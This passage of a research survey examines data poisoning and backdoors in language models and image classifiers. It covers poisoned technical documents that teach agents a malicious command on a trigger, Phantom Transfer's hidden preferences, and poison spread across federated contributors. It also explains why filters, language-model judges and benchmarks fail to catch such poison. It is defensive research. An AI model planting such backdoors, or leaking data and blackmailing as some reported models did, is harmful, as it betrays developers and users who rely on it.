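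Hu and colleagues' most effective poison would be hard for a filter to recognise by its form. Earlier attacks of this kind used imitation conversations, which a filter could look for. This one used ordinary-looking technical documents, written by a language model, that described the trigger and the command as if they were normal practice. The documents covered thousands of topics in dozens of styles, so a search for near-duplicates would probably miss many of them. A defender who knew about the attack could search for the connection between the trigger and the command, which every document had to make. A defender who didn't know about it would have to treat this type of command as suspicious in itself, even though many genuine installation guides contain similar ones.

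Ordinary testing of the finished model wouldn't reveal the backdoor either. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, 2026) describes a method that taught language models a secret response by altering less than 0.005% of the training tokens, even though the secret appeared nowhere in the data. Someone who knows the secret can test for it with very high confidence, but a filter that searches the training text for the trigger or the response would find neither.

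Some defences that work after training also failed against small amounts of poison. In *Malice in Agentland* (2026), a small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time. Four guardrail models, which screen for harmful behaviour, and one defence based on the model's weights failed to detect or prevent the leaks. The tests didn't include dataset filters, so they don't show whether a filter could have found the demonstrations before training.

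### Poison from many contributors

A defender may be able to recognise poisoned examples by their source, even if every example looks normal. An attacker who spreads them across hundreds of websites removes this clue without changing their number or their share of the training data.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model. Each participant trains on their own data and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which combines them. Nobody can filter the whole dataset, so the server usually looks for participants whose changes differ from everyone else's.

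Xie and colleagues showed in *DBA* (2020) that attackers can split the trigger itself into fragments. Each malicious participant trains on only one fragment, and the full trigger appears only when the attackers use the finished model. Their attack evaded two defences that had worked against backdoors planted with the full trigger.

Poison can also enter through honest participants, for example if they all collect data from the same contaminated sources. According to Lelle's summary, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in federated instruction tuning, in work separate from *GradSentry*. They distributed poisoned data, less than 10% of the total, among honest participants. The attack succeeded more than 85% of the time, and existing federated defences failed to catch it.

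Such defences assume that poison comes from a few bad participants, so they can fail when it is spread across all of them. Suppose that 100 participants have 1,000 examples each and 5% of all the examples are poisoned. If five participants hold all the poison, their changes to the model will probably look very different from those of the other 95. But if every participant holds 50 poisoned examples, all the changes lean slightly in the same direction and nobody stands out. The difficulty comes from how the poison is distributed, since 5% is not especially rare. Participants could filter their own data, but each would have only 50 poisoned examples from which to recognise a pattern.

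Having several attackers doesn't always make detection harder. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* also tests an attack that imitates multiple adversaries by poisoning one image dataset with ten different triggers. MMBD detected it 90% of the time and MMBD-CSO 98%. All ten triggers led to the same target class, which probably helped, because these scanners look for a single class that stands out.

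In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once a developer adds clean, contrasting data. This is a problem for any filter that scores each example separately, because the score doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset. Checking each contributor's data by training a separate model on it could also fail, because the backdoor might appear only after the developer combines that data with everyone else's.

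## Screening language-model training data when the attack is unknown

Developers who fine-tune a language model often take their examples from many contributors or have another model write them. They need to remove harmful examples without knowing what an attacker may have planted. Current filters can find poison that contains an odd trigger or a malicious answer, but they miss most poison that consists of ordinary, harmless-looking text. Even a full description of one such attack gave the defender little help against it.

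### How developers screen fine-tuning data

A common method is to have a language model judge the data. It can check one example at a time, or first read a batch to look for suspicious patterns. It flags only what it recognises as suspicious, which depends partly on its instructions. Anomaly detectors score how unusual each text is compared with the rest of the data. They don't need a description of the attack, but they work only if the poison is rare and looks different from ordinary examples.

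Other filters, such as GraCeFul, use gradients. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests another use of them, comparing the gradients of training examples with those of harmful outputs the model produced after training. This might help trace bad behaviour to its cause, but the defender must already have seen the model misbehave.

### What it is worth to know the attack

Draganov and colleagues compared a defender who knows only that poisoning is possible with one who knows the exact attack and its target. Their attack, Phantom Transfer, hides a liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom in short answers to general questions that never mention the target.

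The researchers built their datasets from a standard collection of 52,000 prompts and fine-tuned four language models, including GPT-4.1. They then asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "What is your favourite religion?" Models trained on clean data named the target 0.25% of the time on average, and models trained on poisoned data named it 51% of the time.

One of the filters looks for words that are unusually common in the suspect data. For each word $w$, it calculates

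$$\text{ratio}(w)=\frac{f(w,D_{\text{suspect}})}{f(w,D_{\text{reference}})+\lambda/|D_{\text{reference}}|},$$

where $f(w,D)$ is the share of the words in dataset $D$ that are $w$. The term with $\lambda$, which is set to 1, prevents division by zero when the reference data doesn't contain the word. The filter removes every example with a word whose ratio is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers took a separate clean dataset and chose the lowest value that flagged at most 5% of its examples.

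The uninformed defender used the original answers to the prompts as reference data. The informed defender used a clean version of the suspect dataset, written by the same model in the same brief style, so the two datasets differed only in the poison.

The other filter was a language-model judge, GPT-5.1-mini. For the uninformed defender, the judge read up to 1,000 random examples, described any suspicious themes, and then checked every example for those themes. For the informed defender, the judge received a description of the attack and the target, with a list of direct and indirect signs to look for. The judge answered yes or no, so there was no threshold to set.

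Draganov and colleagues also had GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every answer. As a control, they removed a random 10% of the examples to measure the effect of deleting data without using a detector.

Both filters worked on more obvious poison. Without any information about the attack, each caught every example from an existing benchmark that contained the inserted trigger word "BadMagick". The word filter flagged no clean examples in that test, and the judge flagged 6%, some of which were in fact harmful. On a poisoned dataset about Israeli dishes, where both filters had information about the attack, the judge caught all the poison but the word filter caught none, because it measured the wrong thing.

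The results for Phantom Transfer were much worse. The table gives the range of detection rates over the four targets, and the average attack success rate over 16 combinations of target and model:

| Defence | Poisoned examples removed | Target named after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51% |
| Random removal | 10% | 56% |
| Word filter, uninformed | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word filter, informed | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
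| Judge, uninformed | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Judge, informed | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Rewriting every answer | 0% | 36% |

Every example in these datasets was poisoned, so removing examples at random eliminated more poison than either filter did. The word filter flagged 3.6% of clean data and about the same share of poisoned data, and it reacted to irrelevant features such as code formatting. The uninformed judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset but at most 1.2% of any poisoned one.

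Giving the judge information about the attack raised its average detection rate from 0.7% to 3.1%, and the attack success rate was five percentage points lower. Even this small drop is uncertain, because individual training runs varied a lot. For one model with Stalin as the target, removing a random tenth of the data raised the attack success rate from 2% to 35%.

The judge did find a few real signs. From the dataset that favoured the UK, it removed answers with British expressions such as "bin liners". But it also removed a correct answer about who wrote *Jane Eyre*, and a clean dataset would contain that answer too. Draganov and colleagues had already used the same model to discard any answer in which it detected the hidden sentiment, so the judge had little left to find. A different judge might do somewhat better.

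Rewriting worked better than either filter because it doesn't require identifying the poisoned answers. Models trained on the rewritten data still named the target more than a third of the time.

### A filter trained on the poison itself

Draganov and colleagues also gave a defender labelled examples of the attack. They trained a classifier on clean examples and on poisoned ones for each of the four targets, then removed every example that it didn't classify as clean. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the paper gives the classifier's accuracy as roughly 30% in one place and 40% in another.

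When GPT-4.1 mini was trained on the remaining data, it never named Stalin, the target whose examples the classifier recognised best. Without a filter, it named him 65% of the time. It still named the other three targets between 34% and 56% of the time, compared with 46% to 76% without a filter. Some of that decrease may have come from training on less data, since the filtered datasets contained only 4,266 to 11,965 examples.

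Labelled examples therefore helped more than a description of the attack, but they stopped the attack for only one target in four. A defender facing an unseen attack would have neither labelled examples nor a description of it.

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering and a general anomaly detector also failed. When trained on data filtered by one of these methods, GPT-4.1 mini named the target between 30% and 82% of the time. This is weak evidence against the four methods, because they look for poisoned examples that stand out from clean ones, and these datasets had no clean examples. The researchers also took the feature vectors from a general-purpose sentence model, not from one trained on the poisoned data.

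A backdoored version of the attack gives some evidence about mixed data, because half of its 50,000 examples were clean. Models trained on it favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan, and neither the informed judge nor rewriting removed the backdoor.

An attacker who can add only a few examples would probably fail, though. The success of Phantom Transfer depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Some other backdoors need only a few hundred documents in a corpus of any size. Phantom Transfer mainly threatens developers who get a large part of their data from one untrusted source. They can weaken the attack by adding clean data if they have enough that they trust.

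### Poison among ordinary contributions

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested filters when an attacker supplies only a small part of the dataset, as a single contributor usually does. Their attack makes the finished model more likely to reveal questions that other people contributed. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of training questions that an attacker could extract almost word for word from one model rose from 2.38% to 8.84%.

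To test the filters, they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary examples from a collection of maths problems. They used a language-model judge and three anomaly detectors:

- CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text and flags text that doesn't fit them.
- DATE trains a model on artificial tasks involving words and whole sequences, so that it learns what normal text looks like.
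- SIK converts the vectors that represent each text into a simpler form in which unusual texts should be easier to isolate.

The study reports F1 scores. If precision $P$ is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned and recall $R$ is the true positive rate, the formula is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. A filter that flagged this whole dataset would have 100% recall but only 2% precision, so its F1 would be about 4%. Flagging a random 2% of the examples would give an F1 of about 2%.

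Furukawa and Oprea ran each anomaly detector on the instructions, the responses, and the two together:

| Filter | Instructions | Responses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 37.8% | 13.9% |
| DATE | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | Not tested | Not tested | 2.4% |

The best result came from running CVDD on the responses alone, which a defender wouldn't have known in advance to do. It caught only 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Five of the ten tests caught no poisoned examples.

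Furukawa and Oprea helped the anomaly detectors by setting their thresholds to flag 2% of the texts, roughly the share that was poisoned. A real defender wouldn't know that share. A defender willing to lose more clean data could have flagged more texts, but F1 at a single threshold doesn't show how much more poison that would have caught.

The test may also have hidden a useful sign of poisoning, repetition, because Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicates before running the detectors. On the instructions, DATE had a recall of 40% but a precision of only 2%. If it flagged about 100 texts, two of them were poisoned, and at 40% recall that means there were only about five distinct poisoned instructions in total. The poisoned examples may therefore have repeated a handful of instructions many times before the duplicates were removed.

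The judge assessed whether each example suited the task, responded to the instruction, was safe, protected private information and respected safeguards. It caught 4.1% of the poisoned examples. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, slightly below the share in the whole dataset, so it did no better than guessing. The poisoned examples were relevant and harmless by these criteria, but the harm came from their effect on the model. Furukawa and Oprea don't report testing a judge that knew about this attack.

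Other harmless-looking data can get past a judge. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic stress test in which training data passed safety screening but still made a small model misaligned.

### How GradSentry uses spectral entropy

Zhao and colleagues got much better results with GradSentry, but on poison with a more obvious sign. They reason that a poisoned example has to teach the model two things at once: its normal task, and a link between the trigger and the attacker's answer. That should spread the example's gradient over more directions than usual. The filter measures the spread in five steps:

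1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to the output layer, which converts the model's internal vectors into scores for each possible next token. The result is a large matrix.
2. Keep only the first eighth of its rows and columns to save computation.
3. Find the 16 largest singular values, $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{16}$. Each measures how strongly the gradient acts in one of a set of directions at right angles to each other.
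4. Divide each singular value by the sum of all 16 to get shares $p_1,\dots,p_{16}$, and calculate the normalised spectral entropy
$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j.$$
5. Plot the distribution of the entropies over the whole dataset. If it has a peak of low values and a peak of high ones, put the threshold at the lowest point between them. Otherwise, use 0.7. Flag every example above the threshold.

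The entropy is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread equally over all 16. An equal spread over four directions gives an entropy of $\log 4/\log 16=0.5$, and over eight directions, 0.75. On one dataset, the threshold that best separated clean and poisoned examples was about 0.76.

GradSentry scores each example separately, so it doesn't need the poison to form a recognisable group. Because it caught all the poison in the tests on Llama-2-7B, the attacks never succeeded after the researchers trained the model on the filtered data, and its F1 scores differ only because of false positives:

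| Trigger | WebQA | FreebaseQA | CoQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 71.5% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| Fixed sentence | 73.4% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| Words in several parts of the input | 69.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| Biblical style | 71.1% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 97.7% |

The dataset mattered much more than the type of trigger, which made almost no difference. This supports the suspicion that GradSentry mainly reacts to the malicious link in the poisoned answers.

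GradSentry also caught all the poison at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. When more than half of the data was poisoned, its F1 averaged 98.8%, while neither CUBE nor GraCeFul got above 50%, because both compare examples with each other. At rates of 5% or less, GradSentry's average F1 fell to 82.4%, which means roughly three in ten flagged examples were clean.

On datasets without any poison, GradSentry kept an average of 97.2% of the examples, compared with 79.4% for GraCeFul and 73.4% for CUBE. On WebQA it kept only 89.4%. When the filter can't find two peaks, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7, which may not suit some models. The best thresholds were around 0.70 for two other language models but often around 0.80 for another two, for which 0.7 could flag many clean examples.

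GradSentry's design may depend on the kind of attack used to test it. When Zhao and colleagues used gradients from the model's middle layers instead of its output layer, the filter often flagged nearly everything. They chose the output layer because backdoors change the model's output. This reasoning fits attacks that add a suspicious link, but poisoned answers that look like clean ones might also produce similar gradients in that layer.

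Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how GradSentry works and who added ordinary sentences to the questions and put part of the correct answer before the malicious link. GradSentry still caught all the poison, but the attacker had kept the link, which probably made the poison detectable. They say an attacker could instead design the poisoned examples directly to have low entropy, but leave that test to future work. They didn't test GradSentry on poison like Phantom Transfer or Furukawa and Oprea's attack, where the answers contain no malicious text.

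### Unfamiliar poison and unreadable poison

If a filter misses an attack but would have caught it with more information, it failed because the attack was unfamiliar. In one control test, Draganov and colleagues recreated attacks that hide a code in the answers to harmless multiple-choice questions. Earlier work had shown that such data can get past monitors that check examples one at a time. When the researchers gave a GPT-5 judge a description of the attack and the key to the code, it removed all the coded examples and kept all the ordinary ones. So each coded example contained a sign of the attack that was readable only to someone who knew what to look for.

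Furukawa and Oprea's poison probably belongs in the same group. The poisoned examples share a type of request that is unusual among maths problems, and they seem to repeat a few instructions. A judge given this information could probably find most of them, though an attacker could respond by varying the requests.

In Phantom Transfer, by contrast, knowing the attack didn't help the judge much. One of the examples that favoured the UK asks for 15 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit, and the answer, "59°", is correct and unobjectionable. Most of the examples seem to contain little or nothing that a judge could recognise, however good its instructions.

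The poisoned examples may still contain weak statistical traces, since the trained classifier did better than guessing. Such traces can show that a dataset is poisoned without showing which examples to remove. For example, a test that flags 45% of clean examples and 55% of poisoned ones would be almost useless for filtering. But it would flag about 450 of 1,000 clean examples and about 550 of 1,000 poisoned ones, and if the examples are independent, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. A defender could then reject the whole source. However, developing such a test is difficult without examples of the attack.

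Filters can fail in a similar way when there is no attacker. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted behaviour that a version of Google's Gemini picked up from fine-tuning data written by another model. The behaviour included confusion about the date and, in an artificial scenario, blackmail. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts and their answers from the data didn't stop the behaviour, but having a different model write the answers did. Engels and Nanda don't know which examples or features of the data transmit the behaviour.

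For poison of this kind, checking the finished model may work better than filtering the data. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences, a GPT-5 judge flagged every evaluation of the ordinary Phantom Transfer attack, but also flagged 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The judge did much worse on the backdoored version, where the model showed its preference only if the question contained the trigger.

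## How benchmarks make poisoning defences look stronger than they are

Most tests of poisoning defences use small images, old attacks, and information that a real defender wouldn't have. Published results are therefore probably better than a defender would get against an unfamiliar attack. When Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences under the same conditions, none worked well on all three image collections.

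### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues went through the papers on backdoor defences from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, and added two well-known defences published elsewhere. Most papers tested a defence on three datasets and between one and five attacks. The table shows how common some practices were:

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Published the source code | About 80% |
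| Used MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Tested an adaptive attacker | About 58% |
| Used ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| Reported the defence's running time | About 5% |
| Measured how stealthy the attacks were | 5% (9 papers) |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain tiny pictures in ten classes each, while ImageNet-1K has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Abad and colleagues say of the 73% figure in their introduction that these defences were evaluated "on MNIST or CIFAR-10", but in their conclusion they say "only on". Their data support the first version, because most defences were tested on three datasets, at least one of which must have been something other than MNIST or CIFAR-10.

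The attacks were old. None of the five most common is more recent than 2021, and the top two, BadNets and Blended, both date from 2017. Abad and colleagues name SIG, the attack with wavy stripes, as the newest of the five and date it to 2021. That date seems to be a mistake, because their reference for SIG is a 2021 paper about detecting backdoors, and the attack itself came out in 2019.

Researchers also largely neglected clean-label attacks other than SIG, and most of the triggers they used were visible. Most papers didn't discuss how the defence affects an unattacked model. Many didn't report accuracy on ordinary inputs, so readers couldn't tell whether a defence had stopped the attack by ruining the model.

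Some of these problems were known by 2020. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) tested existing defences on nine image backdoors, and none stopped all nine. Neural Cleanse stopped three, two of them only because the researchers gave it the attacker's target label. Fine-pruning, another defence, removes neurons that ordinary images rarely activate. It had worked on a face-recognition backdoor triggered by sunglasses, but failed on the same backdoor after Veldanda and Garg changed the training settings.

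### Testing the defences again

Abad and colleagues ran their own tests on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four network architectures, five attacks and poisoning rates from zero to 20%. They used each defence's published default settings. They completed 2,798 experiments, not counting runs that timed out or the runs of two model scanners.

On MNIST, two defences did very well. NAD repairs a trained model with the help of clean data, and PDB plants a harmless backdoor of its own to override the attacker's. Both kept accuracy between about 92% and 99% and lowered the attack success rate to between about 10% and 18%. The table shows what happened on the harder datasets at a poisoning rate of 1%, averaged over attacks and architectures:

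| Defence | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success | ImageNet-1K: accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 64.8% | 36.7% | No result | No result |
| Spectral signatures | 57.9% | 63.5% | 16.0% | 84.6% |
| BadExpert, an input-level detector | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| Metasift, which selects clean examples | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |

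NAD's accuracy on ImageNet-1K was no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Its attack success rate of 50% doesn't measure a backdoor, because the rate was also 50% when the data contained no poison. This could happen if each ruined model predicted the same class for every image, and that class was the attacker's target in half the runs. PDB has no result because it couldn't finish within the time limit.

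Metasift, by contrast, ruined models on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked well on the harder ImageNet-1K, so dataset difficulty doesn't explain all the results. The default settings may suit some datasets much better than others.

In the runs without poison, some defences lowered accuracy, which attack success rates would not have shown. Unpoisoned CIFAR-100 models averaged about 80% accuracy without a defence, but four of 13 defences brought this below 40%.

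A defence can also fail on an easy attack. Compatibility clustering looks for groups of examples where training on one group doesn't help a model learn the others. It left BadNets, the simplest of the five attacks, with a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. Researchers who test only difficult attacks, assuming that a defence will stop the easy ones, would miss this failure.

Results also varied between runs of the same experiment. Abad and colleagues tested each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half. A paper that reports only one run could make such a defence look excellent or useless by chance.

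### A score for consistency

To compare how much each defence's results depended on the dataset, Abad and colleagues introduced the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). It starts with one experiment, meaning a particular combination of attack, architecture and poisoning rate, and compares the attack success rate on each of $k$ datasets with the average over all of them. It then averages the differences over all $n$ experiments:

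$$\text{MADS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n}\frac{|a_{e1}-m_e|+\dots+|a_{ek}-m_e|}{k}.$$

Here $a_{e1}$ to $a_{ek}$ are the attack success rates on the $k$ datasets in experiment $e$, and $m_e$ is their average.

Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time on one dataset, 40% on a second and 70% on a third. The average success rate is 40%, and the three rates differ from it by 30, 0 and 30 points. The score is the average of those differences, which is 20. A lower score means more consistent results.

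Consistent results can still be bad. A defence that let the attack succeed 95% of the time on every dataset would have a perfect consistency score of zero. Three defences scored close to zero in the tests: PDB, Trap and Replace, and I-BAU, which tries to make a trained model unlearn its backdoor. But PDB didn't work on ImageNet-1K at all, and the other two had very low accuracy there, with I-BAU averaging about 2%.

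The MADS score also depends on how well the attack works without a defence. Against undefended models, the Blended attack's average success rate was 100% on MNIST, 59% on CIFAR-100 and 88% on ImageNet-1K. A defence that did nothing would therefore score at least 15 on this attack. MADS can show that results are unstable, but readers need to consider it alongside accuracy and the attack's success rate before the defence is applied.

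### What the re-tests leave out

The re-tests cover only images and only 15 of the 183 defences. Several of the 15 repair or protect a model without trying to find the poison, so their failures aren't failures of detection. Two of the five attacks almost never succeeded on MNIST or ImageNet-1K, even without a defence. One of these was Narcissus, the only clean-label attack. That leaves three attacks, all dirty-label, for comparisons across all three datasets.

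Abad and colleagues kept the default settings, which they considered the only fair and realistic choice, but this probably also made several defences look worse than they could be. A defender with clean ImageNet data could have noticed that NAD was destroying the model and tried other settings. The default settings reasonably test what happens when someone uses published code without changes, but they don't show the best each method can do.

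### Tuning on the attack

Researchers can also tune a defence on the attacks they use to test it. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn that this leads to overly optimistic results. They examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common mistakes in every one. The mistakes they looked for included choosing a detection threshold on the test data.

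*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* shows how large an effect tuning can have. The researchers poisoned data for a model that writes short descriptions of code, using three kinds of trigger and three poisoning rates. They tried 28 settings of the spectral signatures filter, varying the model that supplied the feature vectors, the share of data removed and the number of directions used to score examples.

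One trigger inserted randomly varied pieces of unused code. After the filter ran with its usual settings, the attack using this trigger still succeeded 100% of the time. With the best settings, the same filter on the same poisoned data reduced that to 4.29%. The best settings lowered attack success in five of the nine tests. The paper counts six, but in one of those the success rate was zero with either choice of settings.

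The best filter settings changed with the attack, so a defender couldn't just adopt them. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack's average success rate was 10.8% when the filter used ten or more directions and 97.8% when it used three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, using fewer directions worked slightly better. The researchers found the best settings by retraining the model on each filtered dataset and testing it with the real trigger, which a defender facing an unknown attack doesn't have.

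Tuning a detector on separate models poisoned with the same kind of attack is less direct but has a similar effect. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) calls this a "supervised defense" and mentions TrojAI as an example. TrojAI kept its test models secret, so teams could not tune on them, but teams could still prepare for the kind of attack in each round.

### Thresholds that depend on the answer

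Researchers often give a filter the poisoning rate, which they know because they planted the poison. A filter such as spectral signatures uses the rate to set how many examples it removes. If it ranks the poisoned examples as the most suspicious, it can then catch all of them while removing few clean ones. A real defender would have to guess the rate.

According to *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, this kind of help is common. Of the 12 earlier methods it lists for finding or isolating poisoned images, nine need a threshold set by hand and three need clean data. Clean data is a more realistic requirement for many defenders, but a test should still use the kind of clean data they could get. Someone who collected the data from strangers may not have a perfect random sample of the original dataset.

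### Easy attacks and flattering averages

An average detection rate gives each attack the same weight, but an attacker will choose the one that works. Suppose a paper tests nine fixed-patch attacks and one clean-label attack. A filter that catches all the poison from the first nine and none from the last has an average detection rate of 90%. Adding ten more patch attacks that the filter also catches would raise the average to 95% without making the filter any safer.

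PSBD, the filter that did badly on several clean-label attacks in the comparison with SCR, is a real example. Its average detection rate over all twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 was at least 69%, but its lowest was 0.2%. The lowest rate is a better guide to what a well-informed attacker could do.

The choice of poisoning rate can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Abad and colleagues found that 1% and 5% were the most common rates, and only about 5% of papers went as low as 0.5%. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used made up 0.00016% of their largest model's training tokens. Detection often gets worse when poison is rarer, so good results at 5% may not carry over to lower rates.

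Test models can be easier to recognise than models with carefully planted backdoors. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored language models by simple fine-tuning. Many became easier to manipulate in general, and tokens other than the trigger also made them comply with harmful requests. Changes in accuracy on a test of truthfulness ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. A scanner might detect these side effects rather than the backdoor, and then miss a backdoor whose creator had avoided them.

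How well a scanner works can also depend on how the clean part of the model was trained. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used more than 30,000 models to test scanners that need no clean examples. Earlier reported results for these scanners were strong, but they failed on most models that started from pretrained networks, as many developers' models do. Yan and colleagues had made familiar text backdoors harder to detect by changing only how intensively they trained the models.

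### Attackers who know the defence

About 67% of the papers from security conferences tested an adaptive attacker, compared with about 55% of those from AI conferences. A detector that nobody has tried to evade may rely on an assumption that is easy to break.

The model scanner ABS looks for a neuron that can activate a backdoor by itself. Veldanda and Garg made a backdoor that worked only when a picture contained both a yellow triangle and a red square. ABS failed to detect it because no single neuron could activate it.

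A defence can look stronger than it is even when it is tested against an adaptive attack, because its designers usually write the attack themselves and have little reason to spend months breaking their own work. If the attack fails, the reason may be that it was weak or that the defence is strong. Results are more convincing when the attack violates the defence's main assumption and still plants a working backdoor.

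### Attack results depend on the setup too

Tests of attacks have much the same problems. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first reproduced four clean-label attacks under conditions close to those in the original papers, then tested them on a common benchmark with modern networks, standard training methods and stricter limits on how much the attacker could change each image. They also chose the images and classes at random, because some earlier papers had tested only one pair of classes.

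The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10. The first two attacks use no trigger and are meant to make the model misclassify one particular photo. For the last column, the victim retrained only the final layer of a network that the attacker knew.

| Attack | Close to original conditions | Benchmark, training from scratch | Benchmark, retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 1.3% | 22% |
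| Convex polytope | 88% | 0.7% | 33% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 86% | 1.0% | 5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2.7% | 10% |

Small changes to the test setup had a large effect on attack success rates. With a more common training algorithm and standard random changes to the training images, such as cropping and mirroring, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51%, and convex polytope's fell from 88% to 19%. Mirroring the target photo lowered feature collision's success rate to 7%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% but changed the number of images, success rates moved in different directions for different attacks, so the poisoning rate alone doesn't describe how strong an attack is.

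These results mean that published tests can overstate attacks as well as defences. They also show how a defence can get credit for stopping an attack that never worked. In the benchmark, the label-consistent attack succeeded only 1% of the time against a model trained from scratch, so a filter that removed nothing would seem to have stopped it. In *ASSET*'s experiments, a label-consistent attack with the same number of poisoned images succeeded 100% of the time without a filter. Abad and colleagues found that many papers don't report how often the attack succeeds before the defence is applied.

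### False alarms when poison is rare

A detector can have impressive rates and still raise mostly false alarms. If a share $\pi$ of the data is poisoned, the detector's precision, or the share of flagged items that are poisoned, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take an imaginary filter with a true positive rate of 99.5% and a false positive rate of 2%, and use it on a million documents:

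| | 5% poisoned | 250 documents poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 50,000 | 250 |
| Poisoned documents flagged | 49,750 | About 249 |
| Clean documents flagged | 19,000 | 19,995 |
| Precision | About 72% | About 1.2% |

The filter is equally good in both columns, but in the second, only about one flagged document in 81 is poisoned. Someone who spent a minute on each flagged document would need about 337 hours to check them all. They might give up early, because the first few dozen documents could easily all be clean. Arp and colleagues similarly show that when attacks are rare, a detector can have low precision even if its curve of true against false positives looks excellent.

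Counting the flagged documents wouldn't reveal the attack either. A clean corpus of this size would produce about 20,000 false alarms, and the attack adds only about 244 more flagged documents. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 140, even if the defender knew the false positive rate exactly. A true rate of 2.03% instead of 2% would add more flagged documents than the attack does.

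How much low precision matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged documents. If they delete them all, they lose 2% of their clean data and leave only one or two poisoned documents. That would probably stop an attack like the one Souly and colleagues studied, which didn't work with 100 poisoned documents. Low precision is a much bigger problem for a defender who wants to investigate, identify the attacker or decide whether to trust a source. Deletion could also do more harm than losing a random 2% of the clean data if the false alarms are concentrated in rare, useful documents.

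For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned in the second case, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.025%, or 80 times lower. Few tests could confirm such a rate. A filter with no false alarms on 5,000 clean documents could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.06% (at 95% confidence), or about 600 false alarms in a million documents.

### A test that would measure generalisation

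A better test would treat the attack as unknown at every stage, from designing the detector to setting its threshold. It could work as follows:

1. Group attacks into families according to what they change, such as fixed patches, image warping, clean-label patterns, inserted words, sentence structure and writing style. Leave out one whole family while developing the detector, test on that family, and repeat for each of the others. An independent organiser should also keep some recent attacks secret.
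2. Develop a second version of the detector with examples from the missing family, to check whether the first version missed attacks because they were unfamiliar.
3. Fix all settings and thresholds before the test. The defender can set the threshold on clean data to get a chosen false positive rate. To choose other settings, they can plant a backdoor of their own, as Lukas and Kerschbaum did with BadNets. BadNets and similar attacks then can't count as unseen.
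4. Test each attack at several poisoning rates, including about the lowest at which it works, and report the number of poisoned examples as well as the rate. Include datasets without any poison.
5. Report true and false positive rates for every attack, with the worst result as prominent as the average. Repeat each test and show how much the results vary.
6. Retrain the model on the filtered data. Compare its accuracy and attack success with those of models trained on the unfiltered data, after perfect removal of the poison, and after random removal of the same number of examples.
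7. Let an attacker who knows the detector try to evade it, and report these results separately.

The retraining in the sixth step is necessary because the share of poison a filter catches is a poor guide to whether it stops the attack. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.31, where 1 would mean that a filter that caught more poison always stopped the attack more often. The correlation was close to zero at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

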